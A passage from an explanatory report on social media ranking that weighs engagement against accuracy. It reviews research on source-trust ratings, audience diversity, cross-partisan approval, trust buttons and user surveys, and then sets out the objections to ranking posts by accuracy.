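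A platform could simply restore the old formula if the false share is significantly higher than in the held-out group, using a threshold strict enough to account for all twelve checks. With 4,000 labels per group each month, the gap in a single month would have to reach about 1 percentage point to trigger this rule. Pooling six months of labels would lower that to about 0.4 points. This rule keeps the new formula until there is proof of harm. A more cautious platform could keep it only while the data rule out an increase in the false share of more than, say, 0.5 points. Under either rule, rising engagement shouldn't count in the new formula's favour, because engagement is the measure in doubt.

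### What outsiders can do

Outside researchers can do most of the work on posts, but little of the work on ranking changes.

| Step | Outside researchers | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target and label posts blind | Yes | Yes |
| Sample by exposure | Where view counts are public, or from volunteers' feeds | From its own records |
| Compare engagement with labels across posts | With public reaction counts | Also with its private predictions |
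| Test a new formula | By re-ranking posts the platform has already sent | On all available posts |
| Learn from past experiments | Only if the platform shares them | Yes |
| Keep a held-out group after launch | No | Yes |

Few studies published in 2025 and 2026 validate engagement against truth labels, and most of those compare posts or accounts. For example, Li and Gao check posts with Community Notes, and SIMODS compares accounts. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) monitors misinformation on Twitter using NewsGuard's ratings of sources, not labels on posts. El and Zou came closer to testing what happens when someone raises engagement, but they used simulated readers and small language models.

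Recent research on proxies and experiments is much more developed, but it targets commercial outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues discuss long-term platform use, Provenzano studies customer value, and Chen studies purchases. No platform appears to have published a set of ranking experiments with a truth-labelled outcome for each. Without such a set, outsiders can't tell how often real ranking changes behave like the ten invented ones.

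## Which other signals follow accuracy more closely, and what do they cost?

A platform's ranking score can include signals that don't depend on how many people react to a post. Unlike Li and Gao's gate, which only recombines reactions the platform already predicts, the signals in this table need new information about sources, audiences or readers' judgements. Researchers have checked most of them against some standard of reliability, but have seldom measured how they affect people's use of a platform.

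| Signal | Computed from | Checked against | Known effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in sources | Ratings of news sites by invited users | Fact-checkers' ratings of the same sites | Unknown |
| Audience diversity | Spread of a site's visitors across party lines | NewsGuard scores | Slightly worse predictions of which sites people visit |
| Cross-partisan approval | Approval after allowing for raters' viewpoints | Mostly other measures of quality | Little public evidence |
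| Trust buttons | Clicks on "trust" and "distrust" | PolitiFact verdicts | No drop in sharing on a simulated platform |
| Surveys about posts | Answers from a sample of users, extended by a model | A platform's own measures of misinformation | Fewer visits when Facebook demoted posts strongly |

### Asking people which sources they trust

In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked 1,010 people in one experiment and 970 in another how much they trusted 60 news sites. The average ratings, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. A platform could use such averages to rank posts higher or lower based on the sites they link to.

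People might answer less honestly if they knew that their ratings would change what others see. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested this on 984 Americans, who each rated ten mainstream sites, ten hyperpartisan sites and ten sites that published mostly fabricated stories. Half of them first read that the researchers would share the overall results with Facebook so that it could show more content from trusted sites. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings were slightly further apart in that half, but the differences cancelled out in the balanced ratings, which correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.88 among people who had read the message and 0.87 among those who hadn't.

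A message in a ten-minute survey gives people less reason to rate dishonestly than an election campaign does. The platform gets better protection from choosing the raters itself, as a pollster does. If it invites one user in 10,000, somebody with 1,000 fake accounts will probably get no invitations.

Little-known accurate outlets still get low ratings, because participants recognised only about 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the ones they didn't know. Counting only raters who know a site makes the ratings worse, because the people who know a fabricated-news site are often its readers. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand suggest showing raters some sample articles first, or asking them to judge articles without seeing the publisher's name. The high correlations also depend on the choice of sites. Telling CNN from a hoax site is easier than ranking two regional newspapers, and ranking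 a real feed involves more of the harder comparisons.

### Who reads a source

In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) used the web histories of 6,890 Americans to look for a signal of reliability that needs no ratings. Popularity was a poor signal, since a site's NewsGuard score had a correlation of only 0.03 with its number of visitors and 0.05 with its page views.

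The political mix of the visitors was more informative. Participants had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), and the researchers calculated each site's variance:

variance = average of (visitor's position − site's average position)²

A site with equal numbers of visitors at 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 has a variance of 4, while a site with half its visitors at 6 and half at 7 has a variance of 0.25. Among sites with the same average political position, those with more varied audiences tended to be more reliable, with a correlation of 0.38. Giving frequent visitors more weight lowered the correlation to 0.22. The relationship was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican audiences, where an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with about 13 more NewsGuard points, compared with about 3 more for sites with mostly Democratic audiences.

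Bhadani and colleagues then added the diversity signal to a standard recommender, which suggests sites that people with similar habits visit. The suggested sites became more reliable, especially for people whose own reading was least reliable. Without the signal, the recommender often suggested sites that were less reliable than the ones people visited. Adding it made the recommender slightly worse at predicting visits. This loss was statistically significant only in short lists, but the top few places matter most in a feed. The data contained no likes or shares, so the effect on engagement is unknown.

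Someone could manipulate this signal with relatively few fake visitors. Suppose a rumour site has 1,000 visitors, all strong Republicans, so its variance is 0. If somebody sends it 200 fake strong Democrats, the variance rises to 5, higher than that of the genuinely mixed site above. An attacker could also lower a rival site's variance by sending it fake visitors from one side. Bhadani and colleagues reply that platforms already have good data for detecting fake accounts.

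### Approval from people who usually disagree

Audience diversity counts a reader who came to scoff the same as one who came to learn. The method behind Community Notes measures approval instead. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = rater's generosity + item's broad appeal + (rater's viewpoint × item's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from political agreement, and the platform then ranks items by their broad appeal. Suppose 90 right-leaning and 10 left-leaning users rate two posts. The first gets approval from 90% of the right and 10% of the left, or 82 people. The second gets it from 70% of each side, or 70 people. The first post ranks higher by a simple count, but its broad appeal is 50%, halfway between the two sides' approval rates, compared with 70% for the second.

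Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants generally thought that posts with a more diverse audience were of higher quality. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found the same for comments, but it measured quality by signs such as less bullying and more helpful, respectful language, which don't show whether a comment is accurate.

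Community Notes offers better evidence about accuracy, since most claims drawn from helpful notes matched independent judgements. But its raters assess a short text with sources attached, while someone who likes a post may not have checked anything. If a platform applied the Community Notes formula to likes, a false health rumour with no political slant could do very well, and an accurate report that embarrassed one party could do badly. A patient attacker could have some accounts vote with the left and others with the right for months, then have them all approve the same post.

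### Buttons for trust and distrust

Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, tested reaction buttons that relate more directly to truth. They showed 106 Americans 100 posts from PolitiFact, half of them true, with buttons for "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust". Participants liked 6 percentage points more of the true posts than of the false ones. The gap was 10 points for "trust", and participants distrusted 16 points more of the false posts than of the true ones. They also used the trust buttons more often than the like buttons.

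Even a 16-point gap is a weak signal when false posts are rare. The averages imply that participants distrusted about 42% of false posts and 26% of true ones. In a feed where 3% of posts are false, about 95% of "distrust" clicks would be on true posts.

The buttons might also influence what people share. In further experiments, other participants chose which posts to share and saw how many people had supposedly reacted. The published averages imply these sharing rates:

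| Feedback | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|
| **288 participants, 100 posts** | | |
| None | 32% | 24% |
| Likes | 37% | 29% |
| Trusts | 39% | 22% |
| **391 participants, 40 posts** | | |
| None | 26% | 25% |
| Likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% |

Globig and colleagues say that trust feedback reduced the sharing of misinformation without reducing engagement. In the larger experiment, however, it increased sharing of every kind, so people shared more false posts than they did with likes and dislikes. False posts made up a smaller proportion of everything shared, at 43% rather than 47%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a platform wants to reduce the proportion of false posts or the number in circulation.

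The reaction counts came from earlier participants, who had nothing to gain by misusing the buttons. On a real platform, organised groups could press "distrust" on accurate reports that hurt their side. The experiments also tested the buttons only as feedback to people who share posts, not as part of a ranking score.

### Surveys about particular posts

Many platforms ask users about a post they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time. The platform picks the users and posts at random, so the answers are harder to manipulate than buttons that anyone can press. But few posts get any answers, so platforms train models to predict the missing ones. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation.

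Weak predictions can still be useful across billions of views. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020 that added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts it predicted users would call bad for the world. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The second version, which Facebook approved, demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in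 the feed than the first version did, but didn't reduce visits or time spent. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of either effect.

People asked whether a post is good or bad for the world may answer "bad" for an accurate report of a massacre and "good" for a comforting falsehood. Former employees have said that Facebook chose this question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note more generally that a platform can search for an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion, which makes users appear to have made a decision that the company had largely made already.

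### What users want and what they value

Two audits compared X's ranking with what its users say they care about. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, participants rated each tweet in their ranked and chronological timelines by whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24).

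The researchers then made a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked timeline, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without those attacks, the attacks became considerably less common, and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side. But a timeline based on preference alone could easily be less accurate than the ranked one, for instance if most corrections of a party's false claims come from its opponents.

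For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in each person's ranked and Following feeds in September and October 2024. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with them. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The study is observational, and one possible reason for the difference is that X had more right-wing content.

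The researchers' main explanation is that people often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). With the weights X published in 2023, however, that 6.8% would supply roughly half to two thirds of the total score, depending on whether the other interactions were mostly reposts or mostly likes. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the ranking no longer works this way. Bier said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (In the code X released in August 2026, the bonus for mutual followers adds up to 15 points to the reply weight, rather than multiplying it by 15.)

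Neither audit measured accuracy, and a feed can match people's preferences or values while misinforming them. A user who cares about nature, for instance, may welcome a false report that a factory has poisoned a river. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants rank their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order. This result doesn't show whether either order ranks accurate posts higher.

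Accuracy is still one of the things people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed should put first, and they weighed trustworthiness against relevance. A platform that asks only "do you want more of this?" can't tell whether trustworthiness or relevance produced the answer, so it would have to ask about accuracy separately.

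### The case against ranking by accuracy

The most common objection is that nobody should have the power to decide what counts as accurate for billions of people. Facebook came close to having that power after the 2020 US election, when it temporarily gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers. According to Roose and colleagues, CNN, the New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. Because the scores were secret, publishers could hardly appeal against them.

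Defenders can reply that a feed has to put some posts first, and that whoever sets the engagement weights already exercises this power without considering truth. Publishing the scores would answer part of the objection. Letting a balanced crowd or cross-partisan approval decide would answer more of it, but a rule that requires both sides' approval would demote a true claim whenever one side rejects it.

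Accuracy signals may also affect one party more than the other. Facebook employees proposed notifying people who had interacted with false news. Two people familiar with the discussions told the New York Times that policy executives vetoed the idea because most notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this and said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped. A fair signal will demote one side more if that side shares more false stories, so an unequal effect doesn't prove bias. A better test is whether the signal demotes accurate sources on each side equally. Bhadani and colleagues checked how often their diversity signal removed reliable left-leaning and right-leaning sites from the recommendations, and found no consistent difference.

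Errors are a more serious problem because most posts are accurate. The labeller in the earlier example wrongly flagged only 2% of accurate posts, but in a feed where 3% of posts are false, about 45% of its flags would be wrong. A platform can limit the damage by demoting doubtful posts slightly and reserving strong demotion for posts that people have checked and found false. Demotion can also affect far more than its intended targets. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically established whether Facebook's changes mainly affected untrustworthy sources or all news.

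A platform could let people who would rather choose for themselves turn an accuracy signal off, but the default setting strongly affects what people end up with. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on hiding the number of likes, which found that 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Making an accuracy signal optional protects the few who object strongly, but the platform still influences everyone else through its choice of default.

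Platforms also worry that people will use a more accurate feed less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that removing reshared posts on Facebook in 2020 substantially reduced content from untrustworthy sources but also reduced clicks and reactions. How much use falls depends heavily on the method. Replacing the ranked feed with a largely chronological one that year cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. The weaker "bad for the world" demotion caused no detectable drop in use, and Facebook's and YouTube's long experiments with quality signals suggest that some early losses reverse.

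A platform could also change how it treats engagement only on sensitive subjects, without judging what is true. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Workshop participants had often found that engagement and quality conflict most on politics and health, so a change limited to those subjects should reduce engagement less than a change to all subjects.

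*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent field experiment. It used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, which could add posts to a feed as well as reorder it. According to the paper's title, the rankings reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". The engagement result is encouraging, but a feed can become less polarising without becoming more accurate. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, including about 1,300 for each new ranking. If people who disliked their new feed removed the extension sooner, the results would understate any loss of engagement.

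Another objection is that accuracy isn't worth much of a sacrifice, because false posts are rare and seldom change minds. *The cultural ecology of social media* describes flagged misinformation as a tiny minority of online content and argues that people rarely change their beliefs just because they have seen a message. How rare the problem looks depends on what is counted and what it is compared with. According to *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, 20% of the time people spend on news on the four largest social media sites goes to content linking to 98 fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan websites. That category is much broader than false posts, and news is only a small part of most feeds. The point about beliefs is stronger, since Facebook's 2020 experiments found no measurable change in them over three months. It supports choosing signals that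 require little sacrifice and concentrating on the minority of users who see most of the unreliable content.
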